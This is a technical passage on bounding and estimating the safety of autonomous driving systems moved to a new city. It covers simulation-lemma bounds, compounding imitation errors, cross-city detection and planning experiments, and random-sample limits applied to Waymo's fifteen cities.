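Suppose that, given everything so far, including the system's last action, the distribution of the next scene differs between the two cities by at most $\delta$ in total variation. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of whole trajectories of $T$ steps from the same starting scene. The overlap of two distributions, meaning the sum of the smaller of their two probabilities for each outcome, equals one minus their total variation distance. A trajectory's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so

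$$\sum_\tau\min\{P_A(\tau),P_B(\tau)\}\;\ge\;\sum_\tau\prod_{t=1}^{T}\min\{p_A(x_t\mid\text{past}),\,p_B(x_t\mid\text{past})\}\;\ge\;(1-\delta)^T$$

because each step keeps at least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap that remained. The distance between the trajectories is therefore at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$, which is never more than $T\delta$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this argument for the distribution of scenes at a given step. With $\delta=0.001$ and ten steps a second, the limits are as follows.

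| Steps | Driving time | Simple limit, $T\delta$ | Sharper limit, $1-(1-\delta)^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 1 | 0.63 |
| 6,000 | 10 minutes | 6 | 0.998 |

For a system that fails once in 100,000 ten-second scenarios, a useful additive bound would need $\delta$ to be about one in ten million.

Density ratios grow even faster. If no next scene is more than 1.01 times as likely in B as in A, a trajectory of 100 steps can be up to $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely. Over 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000. The ratio bound worked well for rare failures when each scenario was a single draw, but it is too loose to be useful over a long trip if an operator knows only the ratio for each step.

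### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards or costs, has its own version of this bound. The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's expected total cost can differ between two environments, typically a simulator and the real world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and the cost of a given scene and action is the same in both environments, the older form of the lemma and Lobel and Parr's sharper one are

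$$|J_A-J_B|\;\le\;\delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad|J_A-J_B|\;\le\;H-\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

For 100 steps and $\delta=0.001$, the two bounds on the cost difference are 4.95 and 4.79, where the largest possible cost is 100. The horizon $H$ is squared because an early difference can add cost at every later step. A crash that counts once per scenario does not accumulate in this way, so its probability changes by at most the 0.095 in the table.

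Lobel and Parr use an example with two states to show that no better general formula exists. In one environment, the system stays in the good state forever. In the other, it has a chance $\delta$ at each step of moving into the bad state, where it stays. If the system instead had a 10% chance of returning to the good state at each step, it would spend an average of 0.89 of the 100 steps in the bad state, rather than 4.79.

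In the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the per-step distance is an average over the scenes that the policy visits in one of the two environments, so the lemma doesn't require the two cities to be alike everywhere. An operator could take those scenes from the record in A, but would also have to know how each would have continued in B.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, also allow the starting scenes to differ. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a cost $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ as much, their limit on the difference is

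$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step, $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance between the distributions of starting scenes, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the average distance between the distributions of next scenes. Maps and traffic counts can tell an operator something about $\varepsilon_0$. They say little about $\varepsilon_T$, which depends on how other people respond to the car, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it counts 99 times as much.

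### Mistakes and recovery

The best-known result on compounding comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenes that the *expert* meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that over $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert. One wrong action can take the copy into scenes the expert never demonstrated, where it may go on making mistakes until the end. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the square as an inability to get back on track. It can be worse for continuous actions such as steering: *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs apparently harmless settings in which the error grows exponentially with the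 horizon.

A common way to prepare for a new city, B, is to record human driving there, run the software on the recordings, and count how often it would have acted differently. The resulting disagreement rate is $\varepsilon$, measured in the scenes the human driver met. Over a ten-minute trip of 6,000 steps, a rate of one disagreement in 100,000 steps gives $T^2\varepsilon=360$ bad steps in the worst case.

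Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show what improves if the disagreement rate comes from the copy's own scenes. Call that rate $\varepsilon'$, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

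If the expert can always recover from an error within about ten steps, $u$ is about 10, and the same trip at the same error rate has at most 0.6 extra bad steps. But $u$ depends on the place as well as the driver. A drift of 30 centimetres is easy to correct in a wide lane but may be harder to correct beside a row of parked cars, so a system with the same error rate in both cities can do more harm in the one with narrower streets.

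The training method DAgger lets the system drive, has an expert give the right action for each scene it reaches, and retrains it on all the data so far. An operator who sends the system into B with a safety driver also collects scenes that the system reaches through its own driving. But the system is then already driving in B, so the evidence no longer rests on B's similarity to A.

### A whole scenario as one input

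The classical theory can still be used if we treat a complete scenario, or a complete trip, as one input and record whether it ended in failure. The input then includes everything the system and the other road users did, so the earlier bound for a fixed system still applies, with the total variation distance now taken between distributions of whole trajectories. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) first states the simulation lemma in this form, then splits the distance into steps.

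Treating a whole sequence of steps as one input makes the set of possible inputs much larger. If each of 100 steps falls into one of 32 categories, there are about $10^{150}$ possible sequences, far too many to estimate the distance using recordings without further assumptions. The sample must also come from the system's own driving in B.

The input could instead include only what the system cannot influence. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, model a pedestrian's next position as a function of the pedestrian's and car's current positions, the car's action and a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The starting scene and the intentions would together make a proper input, because their distribution is the same whatever the car does, but cameras do not record intentions.

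A hypothetical unprotected left turn, made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, shows how much the choice matters. The system takes gaps that are comfortable only if the oncoming driver slows slightly. Cities A and B have identical junctions, speeds and gaps, but drivers in A yield more often.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver yields | 95% | 70% |
| Oncoming driver does not yield | 5% | 30% |
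| Failures when the driver does not yield | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures per 100,000 turns | 1 | 6 |

If the input is the scene at the moment the turn begins, the distance between the cities is 0, and an operator who assumed covariate shift would expect one failure per 100,000 turns in B. The true rate is six per 100,000. If the input is the whole turn, the distance is 0.25, and the additive bound allows up to 25,001 failures per 100,000. The density ratio for whole turns gives a much tighter bound. Turns in which the other driver doesn't yield are six times as common in B as in A, so the ceiling is six per 100,000, which equals the true rate.

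Measuring the ratio also takes fairly few turns. A thousand supervised turns in each city would put it between about 4.5 and 8, whereas showing directly that the system fails in fewer than 6 of every 100,000 turns takes 50,000 turns without a failure. Whether the smaller sample is enough depends on the third row of the table. If drivers in B who don't yield also approach faster, the failure rate in those turns will be higher there, and a thousand turns will be too few to detect it.

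Ordinary manual driving would be a poor way to measure the ratio. If local drivers know that others seldom yield and take such a gap in only one turn in 50, observing a thousand cases would require 50,000 manual turns. They may also choose moments when the oncoming car is already slowing, which would make drivers in B seem more likely to yield to the system than they are. A test driver could avoid both problems by deliberately taking the gaps that the system would take.

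### Guarantees under a bounded shift

Several recent papers prove guarantees for a system that acts in a changed environment, provided the change stays within an assumed limit. Many use *conformal prediction*, which takes past prediction errors and finds a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of new ones. A planner that stays at least this far from the predicted path of every other road user then avoids collisions at least 90% of the time, as long as the distribution of errors doesn't change. The robust versions widen the margin to allow for a shift in that distribution.

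In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat the whole trajectory as a single unit and forecast during operation whether a drone swarm will complete its task as specified. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a car's path using synthetic prediction errors that a generative model produces for the currently observed traffic. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with a pedestrian who reacts to the car, so every change to the car's plan changes the pedestrian's behaviour. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a few numbers, which the system estimates from real data after training in simulation.

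| Work | System | Assumed limit on the shift | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | Simulated drone swarm | Simulated and deployed trajectories differ by at most $\epsilon$ in an f-divergence | Forecasts are valid with a chosen probability |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Simulated car with two moving obstacles | Synthetic and real prediction errors differ by at most $r$ | No collision in a run, with probability at least 90% |
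| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Simulated car and pedestrian | The pedestrian's path moves by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the car's plan | At least 90% of runs are safe after an update, with 95% confidence |
| *Transferable Reinforcement Learning* | Policy moved from simulation to reality | Cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of error in describing the environment | Real cost is at most the training limit plus $L$ times the expected error |
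| Tangri and Calliess | Three simulated control tasks | None | With probability at least 90%, no policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit |

The safety guarantee for real runs depends mostly on the assumed size of the shift. If the total variation distance between simulated and real trajectories is 0.095, a system that is safe in 99.5% of simulated runs is safe in at least 90% of real ones. Above 0.1, even a perfect simulated record cannot guarantee 90%. A difference of 0.001 per step exceeds 0.1 after 106 steps.

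Zhao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that $\epsilon$ is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting that engineers can raise for extra caution. Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know $r$ without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments already seen. For an operator without data from B, the second option is circular because it uses the claim that the two areas are similar to set the size of the shift meant to test that claim.

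Rahaman and colleagues' experiment shows the value of recovery through replanning. They tried ten environments in which the obstacles moved slightly faster and headed for different points. A planner with margins from the original environment often broke the safety limit when it planned only once, at the start. It had fewer collisions when it replanned at every step, even where its predictions were poor. The planners with widened margins met the 90% target in all ten environments. The guarantee does not cover the obstacles' reactions to the car, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

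Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do account for the pedestrian's reactions to the car. After each set of 1,000 runs, they measure the margin that the current plan needs, then add $\beta$ times the change in the plan before using the new plan. Without that addition, the margin covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds. A finite $\beta$ is possible because their simulated pedestrian moves away from the car smoothly, whereas a slight change in the car's speed can reverse a real pedestrian's decision about whether to step off the kerb.

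Tangri and Calliess avoid assuming a size of shift by collecting data in the real environment with a policy already known to be safe there. To judge a new policy, they weight each recorded trajectory by how much likelier the new policy was to take the same actions:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the safe policy, $\tilde\pi$ the new one, and $a_i$ the action in situation $s_i$. The behaviour of other road users cancels out because both policies operate in the same city, so the method needs no model of it. With a poor simulator, the method only takes longer to approve a policy. In tests, the method stayed within its safety guarantee on all three tasks, while a method that learned directly in the real environment often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

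The weights, however, multiply at each step, like any other density ratio. If the safe policy takes the new policy's preferred action 90% of the time, only about one trajectory in 38,000 matches it for 100 steps, and that trajectory gets a weight of about 38,000. The guarantee requires a known cap on the weights, independent trajectories and an environment that does not change. It also requires the safe policy's action probabilities, which nobody has for human drivers, so manual driving in B could not serve as the baseline. An operator could start with a very cautious version of the software and use its trips to approve less cautious ones, but would first have to show that the cautious version is safe in B.

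## What cross-city experiments show

A distance between two areas could be useful even if every bound that contains it is too loose. If performance reliably fell as some measured distance grew, an operator could check the pattern in cities where it already drives and then apply it to city B. Testing this would require measuring both the distance and the loss of performance for many pairs of areas, and keeping some pairs out of the fitting to check the result. Most cross-city experiments measure only the loss of performance.

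### Cars of different sizes

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a car detector on each of five public data sets and tested it on all five. The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car using data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to nearby surfaces. Its score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed cars and false alarms. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the space that the two boxes cover together. The table gives the scores for nearby, unobstructed cars in four of the data sets.

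| Trained on | Tested on KITTI (Karlsruhe) | Tested on nuScenes (Boston, Singapore) | Tested on Lyft (Palo Alto) | Tested on Waymo (San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

A detector trained on data from Karlsruhe scored 82.5 on data from that city and 11.9 on Waymo's American data. It found most of the American cars but got their size wrong. When Wang and colleagues replaced the detected cars' predicted sizes with their true sizes, the score rose to 77.1. The best-selling car in the United States was about five metres long, compared with about four metres in Germany.

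Their correction adjusted each labelled car in the German training data, and the laser points on it, by the difference in average car size between the two places. They then continued training the detector. The score rose to 53.3, which closed 56% of the gap to a detector trained on Waymo's own data. The correction required only average car dimensions, which sales figures can supply, and no labelled American scenes. Training on ten labelled scenes from the target scored higher, at 70.9.

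Some of this loss belongs to $\lambda$ in Theorem 2. A lidar sees only the near side of a car, so a detector has to infer the rest from its training data. For the same laser points on a rear bumper, the correct bounding box may be short in Karlsruhe and long in Phoenix. A comparison of laser scans from the two cities could miss that difference, although it is visible in car sales statistics.

It is less clear how much the error matters for driving. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) criticises the standard scores for depending too much on object size when a detector changes domain. Braking depends on the position of the rear bumper of the car ahead, so an error in the length of that car may do no harm.

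"Loss" can also be measured against either the detector's score on its original dataset or the score of a detector trained on the new one. The nuScenes detector scored 38.1 on nuScenes and 38.2 on Lyft's data, so it had no loss by the first measure. A detector trained on Lyft's data scored 87.3 there, so the loss by the second measure was 49 points.

### Changing the city but not the equipment

The five data sets were also recorded with different sensors. Waymo's has about ten times as many laser points per car as nuScenes, so the table combines the effects of a new place and a new scanner. An operator who sends the same vehicles to a new city keeps the same scanner and changes only the place.

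*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's data, compares San Francisco with Phoenix and Mountain View using the same sensors and labels. It finds a "pronounced domain gap" in object detection, so a change of city can matter by itself. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) instead varies the cameras, recording the same scenes with two sets on one simulated car, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cameras. *DriveE2E* (2025) attributes most of a detector's drop in accuracy between its own simulated scenes and nuScenes to the sensor data, but the surroundings also differ between the two.

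Data sets also differ in how they are labelled. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found that scores fell sharply between data sets even when it counted only object types labelled in both. It suggests that the drop depends partly on annotation policy and on how large objects appear. *LanePerf* (2025), which estimates the accuracy of lane detectors without labels, abandoned a test across data sets because their lane annotations differ in style. Some of the errors counted in such a test are only differences in annotation.

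The loss also depends on the system. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) compares three models that predict where road users will go and perform about equally well when trained and tested on the same data set. When the models were trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on the larger Waymo data set, the smallest model, which has the most built-in assumptions about motion, did best. When they were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, all three did poorly. A distance calculated from the two data sets alone would be the same for all three models, and a symmetric distance would also be the same in both directions.

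### Planning in Boston and Singapore

Two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, both include data from Boston and Singapore, so researchers can change the city without changing the dataset. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner on Boston data alone and tested it on data from three districts of Singapore. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and how often planned paths hit something.

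| Tested in | Path error (metres) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10% |

The Singapore districts of One-North and Queenstown have almost the same path error, but One-North's collision rate is more than four times as high. Path error would therefore be a poor guide to collisions even within one city, and a single domain distance between Boston and Singapore would hide the difference between districts.

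The rise from 0.01% is hard to interpret. The usual nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames for both cities together, and 0.01% of that is less than one frame. *RoCA* (2025) also reports much smaller performance losses for the same planner and the same move between cities, with a path error of 0.544 metres and a collision rate of 0.114% before it applies its own improvements. Differences in training or scoring must therefore explain much of the gap.

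Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, ran a fuller test on nuPlan's four cities. They fine-tuned a planner on three cities at a time and tested it on all four. They scored each planned path by its largest sideways movement, in metres, from the line of the lane where it starts.

| City | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without this city | Fine-tuned with this city |
|---|---|---|---|
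| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.15 to 3.49 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.42 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.10 to 5.61 |

Leaving a city out of training made almost no difference to the planner's scores. Singapore has the worst score whether or not the planner was trained there, so the high score is due more to Singapore's scenes than to the planner's unfamiliarity with them. The original planner had also been trained on nuPlan, so the omitted city may not have been new to it.

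The score is a weak measure of driving, because a planner that correctly turns a corner moves a long way sideways. All these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner proposes a path but the car never follows it. When Li and colleagues let the planner drive in a simulator where other traffic reacts, fine-tuning made it worse in all four cities. In Singapore, the overall driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598 and compliance with the edges of the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76, although the sideways movement had improved by 35%. In a separate test on Japanese maps, one method had very little sideways movement because it planned nearly the same path in every scene.

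### Plotting distance against loss

A few studies measure both quantities. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to compress and rebuild images from one data set. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less well, so the paper measures the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between the quality of rebuilt images from that data set and from another. It compares this distance with the loss of a second network, which labels every pixel as road, car and so on. The data came from German cities (Cityscapes), the United States (Berkeley DeepDrive, or BDD) and Karlsruhe (KITTI).

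| Tested on | Distance from Cityscapes | Loss when trained on Cityscapes (points) | Distance from BDD | Loss when trained on BDD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training images | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Cityscapes, validation images | 1.31 | 14.5 | 0.74 | 9.9 |
| BDD, training images | 8.53 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 |
| BDD, validation images | 8.29 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 | 3.77 | 9.7 |

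They summarised the relation with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger loss and −1 if it never does. It was 0.6 for the networks trained on Cityscapes and 0.8 for those trained on BDD. But each figure is based on five test sets, two of which come from the home data. Among the three foreign sets alone, the correlation is −0.33 for Cityscapes and +0.33 for BDD. The distance separates home data from foreign data and correctly shows that moving from Cityscapes to BDD is much harder than the reverse, but it does not reliably rank the foreign places.

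Löhdefink and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the distance is more than twice its value for new images from the training domain. For the networks trained on BDD, this limit is 1.02. KITTI exceeds it and Cityscapes does not, although the losses on the two data sets are nearly equal. The researchers derived the limit from these same results and did not test it on other data sets.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) cite Theorem 2 as the inspiration for *Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection*. They calculated three distances from a detector's internal features: one based on averages (maximum mean discrepancy), one based on covariances, and a version of the Wasserstein distance. They compared these with the loss of accuracy in 26 tests, which changed the weather or the time of day but not the city. Larger distances went with larger losses. For numerical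 evidence, they measured how closely the bar chart of distances resembles the bar chart of losses. This measure is not a correlation and does not predict the loss in a new place.

Their figures for real American driving scenes also suggest a simpler explanation. The detector's accuracy for cars was between 77.3 and 77.6 in the four daytime conditions (cloudy, overcast, rainy and snowy) and between 62.0 and 70.5 in the three night conditions. Any distance that separates day from night would therefore seem to predict accuracy here.

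Doan and colleagues then used the covariance distance to decide when to retrain a detector, with one threshold for all data sets. On KITTI images with artificial fog, the distance for a visibility of 375 metres fell below the threshold, so they did not retrain the detector, which scored 86.6. Retraining on labelled foggy images would have raised the score to 92.9, though some of that gain may come from the extra training alone. They acknowledge that people have to choose the threshold by hand, because the distances cover different ranges in different data sets and the same threshold has different effects.

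*IDDA* (2020) is the only one of these comparisons that even partly isolates the effect of changing city. It used synthetic images to compare changes of viewpoint, weather and city. The change of city had the largest distance and the largest loss, but the scenes from the new city were also rainy. With only three kinds of change, the largest distance would match the largest loss by chance one time in three.

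Work on language has more data. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) compared a measure of the distance between kinds of text with the loss of performance in seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between this distance and the drop from the home score, which is the score in the domain where a model was trained, ranged from −0.02 to 0.53. The difference between the two domains' home scores predicted the drop far better, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.98. This is partly arithmetic, because the drop equals that difference plus the shortfall from a model trained in the new domain. An operator who wants to predict a drop still needs to know how hard city B is, as well as how different it is.

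Li and colleagues' tests in Japan give evidence on two other measures of similarity, scene features and distance on the map. Their planner had four versions, each specialised for one training area, and they tried to predict which would do best in a new place. A classifier using 38 features of a scene could identify the training area without error, but when it chose a version for each new scene, it picked the best one 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Distance was also unreliable. In a dense urban area whose nearest training area was a university campus in Tokyo, the version specialised for that campus performed worst of the four.

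Measuring how the system behaves may work better than comparing places. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) disturbs a detector's internal features and measures how far its boxes move. Across test sets, this stability tracked accuracy more closely than average thresholded confidence did. But like confidence, it can fail to reflect the worst failures, because the detector produces no box for a pedestrian it misses.

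### Real scenes and their synthetic copies

*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence that a system relies on in two settings. The study used 2,126 pairs of images, each a real KITTI photograph and a computer-generated copy of the same scene. It tested three finished systems, which steer, mark the drivable area and find lane lines.

For each image, an optimiser searches for a small change to the pixels that would push the system's output towards a chosen value. The method averages the change over each of 19 kinds of object, such as road, building and traffic sign. A high average means the output depends heavily on that kind of object. The C-DFF score is the mean squared difference between the 19 averages for the photograph and those for its copy.

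Buildings mattered less to the drivable-area and lane-line systems in the synthetic images than in the real ones. In the earlier example of stop signs and painted lines, this kind of finding could show that a system stops for the line before anyone uses it in a city where signs and lines occur separately.

The method as it stands cannot compare two cities, because it needs matched images and no street in B is a copy of one in A. The experiment did not test whether a high score predicts mistakes. The results for the steering system are less trustworthy because the optimiser typically missed its target by 0.40 in a check on 50 images, when the tolerance was 0.08.

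Safaei and colleagues set their pass thresholds at percentiles. They chose one so that 90% of the pairs from three driving sequences passed, and that share would have passed however large the mismatch was. On two other sequences, 97% of pairs passed for the drivable-area system and fewer than 90% for steering. They call the thresholds "operational summaries for a fixed split, not safety guarantees".

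### From test scores to crashes

Different measures of performance on the same test can move in opposite directions. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, divided Waymo's motion data into ordinary and unusual scenes, which kept the sensors and labels fixed. In one test, they took the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removed those road users. On average over five prediction models, the error in the final position rose by 21%, while the rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, probably because fewer road users were left to collide with.

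*CORAL* (2026) trained a simulated car in one town and tested it in eight, with no other traffic. The car completed 94% of its trips in a town where it left the route unusually often, and 83% in another where it almost never did. An operator would therefore rank these two towns in opposite orders depending on which measure it used.

Harmless and dangerous mistakes also count equally in an average score. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in both A and B, so it has the same score in both cities. If one in 1,000 of its misses in A involves someone within braking distance, compared with one in 100 in B, a miss is ten times as likely to be dangerous in B.

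The tests are also far too small to show anything about rare failures. Even if a test had no failures, the rule of three would give the following upper limits on the failure rate at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were independent.

| Test | Cases | Upper limit on failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, open-loop, per nuPlan city | 50 | 6,000 |
| *CORAL*, per town | 100 | 3,000 |
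| Wang and colleagues, simulated driver from Boston in Singapore | 800 | 375 |
| nuScenes validation frames, all cities | 6,019 | 50 |

None of these studies tests whether a measured distance predicts crash rates. Such a test would need a lot of driving. For a system that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, two million scenarios per city would produce about 20 failures in a typical city and 40 in a city with double the rate, which is just enough to tell them apart. Ten cities would take 20 million scenarios and give 45 pairs, though the pairs would not be independent because each city appears in nine of them. The operator would already have measured the failure rate in all ten cities, so the fitted relation would be useful only for other cities.

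## Statistical models that carry evidence from old areas to a new one

An operator that knows its failure rate in ten cities can estimate a range for an eleventh without measuring any statistical distance between them. The ten rates show how much cities differ, and if the eleventh is a typical city, its rate probably lies in the same range. A second approach takes the record from one old city and an assessor's confidence that the new city is no worse, and calculates how much the record can count as evidence about the new city. Neither approach uses $\lambda$ or a hypothesis class.

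### Cities as a random sample

Suppose a system would be unsafe in a share $q$ of all cities, and the operator chose its $n$ cities at random. The chance that all $n$ prove safe is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the exact form of the rule of three, with cities in place of scenarios. It also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next randomly chosen city is unsafe.

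| Cities, all of them safe | Upper limit on the chance that the next is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In July 2026 Quartz listed 11 cities with a public Waymo service. Three more opened at the start of September, and Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). Even if Waymo's system is safe in all 15, the limit is 18%. More driving in the same cities would not lower it, because the formula uses the number of cities, not miles.

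A service can also open in a city before it has driven enough miles there to establish a safety record. Waymo (2025) did not compare its vehicles with human drivers in Atlanta or Mountain View because it had driven too few miles there. Waymo's analysis of driving up to June 2026 covers five metropolitan areas, and five successes in five areas would still leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate. In Atlanta, the smallest of the five, the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles. If a certain kind of crash had never happened there, the upper limit on its rate under the rule of three would be about one per 2.9 million miles.

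It also isn't always clear what to count. 商傳媒 notes that Waymo launched in San Antonio and later suspended the service. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first rides there serve the area around the main strip, so a safe record on those rides would be weak evidence of safety in the rest of the city.

The larger problem is that no operator picks cities at random. Las Vegas has attracted all the big robotaxi companies because it has many visitors in a compact area. Waymo's launch in Denver is part of a deliberate move into colder places, and Quartz reports that the company first trained its software for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Choices like these can make a record of safe launches look like stronger evidence about the next city than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate cities are unsafe, and the operator recognises them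 and leaves them until last. After 70 safe launches the formula gives a limit of 4%, but the next city is certain to be unsafe.

An operator could reply that the relevant population is launches that have passed its own checks, not cities in general. The 18% would then apply to the next launch that passes, which is closer to what a safety case needs, but only if the launches stay comparable. Las Vegas opened with a new vehicle and the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while most of the older record comes from the fifth. Earlier launches in Phoenix or Miami also could not show how the system would handle a first winter in Denver.

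### Guarantees for the next draw

Learning theory has a general version of this argument. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studies a learner that meets a stream of tasks, each of which is a domain in the sense used here. A fixed probability distribution $Q$ determines which tasks turn up. From a sample of tasks, the learner chooses a hypothesis class that should contain a good rule for the next one. If every candidate class contains a single rule, the deployed system $h$, the quantity that Baxter bounds is the system's average error over cities:

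$$\mathrm{er}_Q=E_{P\sim Q}\big[\varepsilon_P(h)\big]$$

To estimate this average to within $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, Baxter's theorem asks for at least

$$n\ge\frac{256}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal C}{\delta}$$

tasks, where $\mathcal C$ measures how many essentially different classes the learner can choose from. Even with $\mathcal C=1$, a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 130,000 cities. The constants are very loose. For one fixed system, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, brings the number down to 150. That is still ten times as many cities as Waymo serves, for a margin thousands of times larger than the failure rates that matter.

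A system with a low average error can still perform badly in some cities. Baxter acknowledges that the theorem "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks", but it does limit how common such tasks are. By Markov's inequality, the share of cities with an error of at least $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{er}_Q/\gamma$. If the average is 2 failures per 100,000 scenarios, up to 20% of cities could have 10 or more per 100,000.

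Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) apply the same idea to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. They treat a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles, as one random draw. They run a control policy in it for a fixed time and assign the policy a loss between 0 and 1. The environment includes only what the robot cannot influence, which avoids the feedback problem described earlier. For a city, the environment would have to include how every other driver would respond to anything the car might do.

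As in the PAC-Bayes bounds for domain adaptation, the guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from a distribution $P$. The engineers choose a starting distribution $P_0$ before they see any environments, and $P$ afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $N$ training environments,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\;\le\;C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

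The KL divergence is the price of tuning: the further $P$ moves from $P_0$ to suit the training environments, the weaker the guarantee becomes.

In their first experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a vehicle with a depth sensor that had to cross a space containing 20 to 40 cylinders. They chose among 50 simple steering policies and calculated the ceiling at 99% confidence with a sharper version of the formula. They then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

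| Training environments | Ceiling on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These are good results for a guarantee of this kind. They also carried over to hardware, where a small drone got through 18 of 20 new obstacle courses, compared with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% on simulated ones. But the program that generated the training environments actually drew them at random, and each simulation took about a hundredth of a second.

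For a system fixed in advance that has zero loss in all 15 cities, the formula above gives a ceiling of 41% at 95% confidence, and the sharper version gives 29%. Both are weaker than the 18% ceiling from simple counting because they also allow for losses between 0 and 1.

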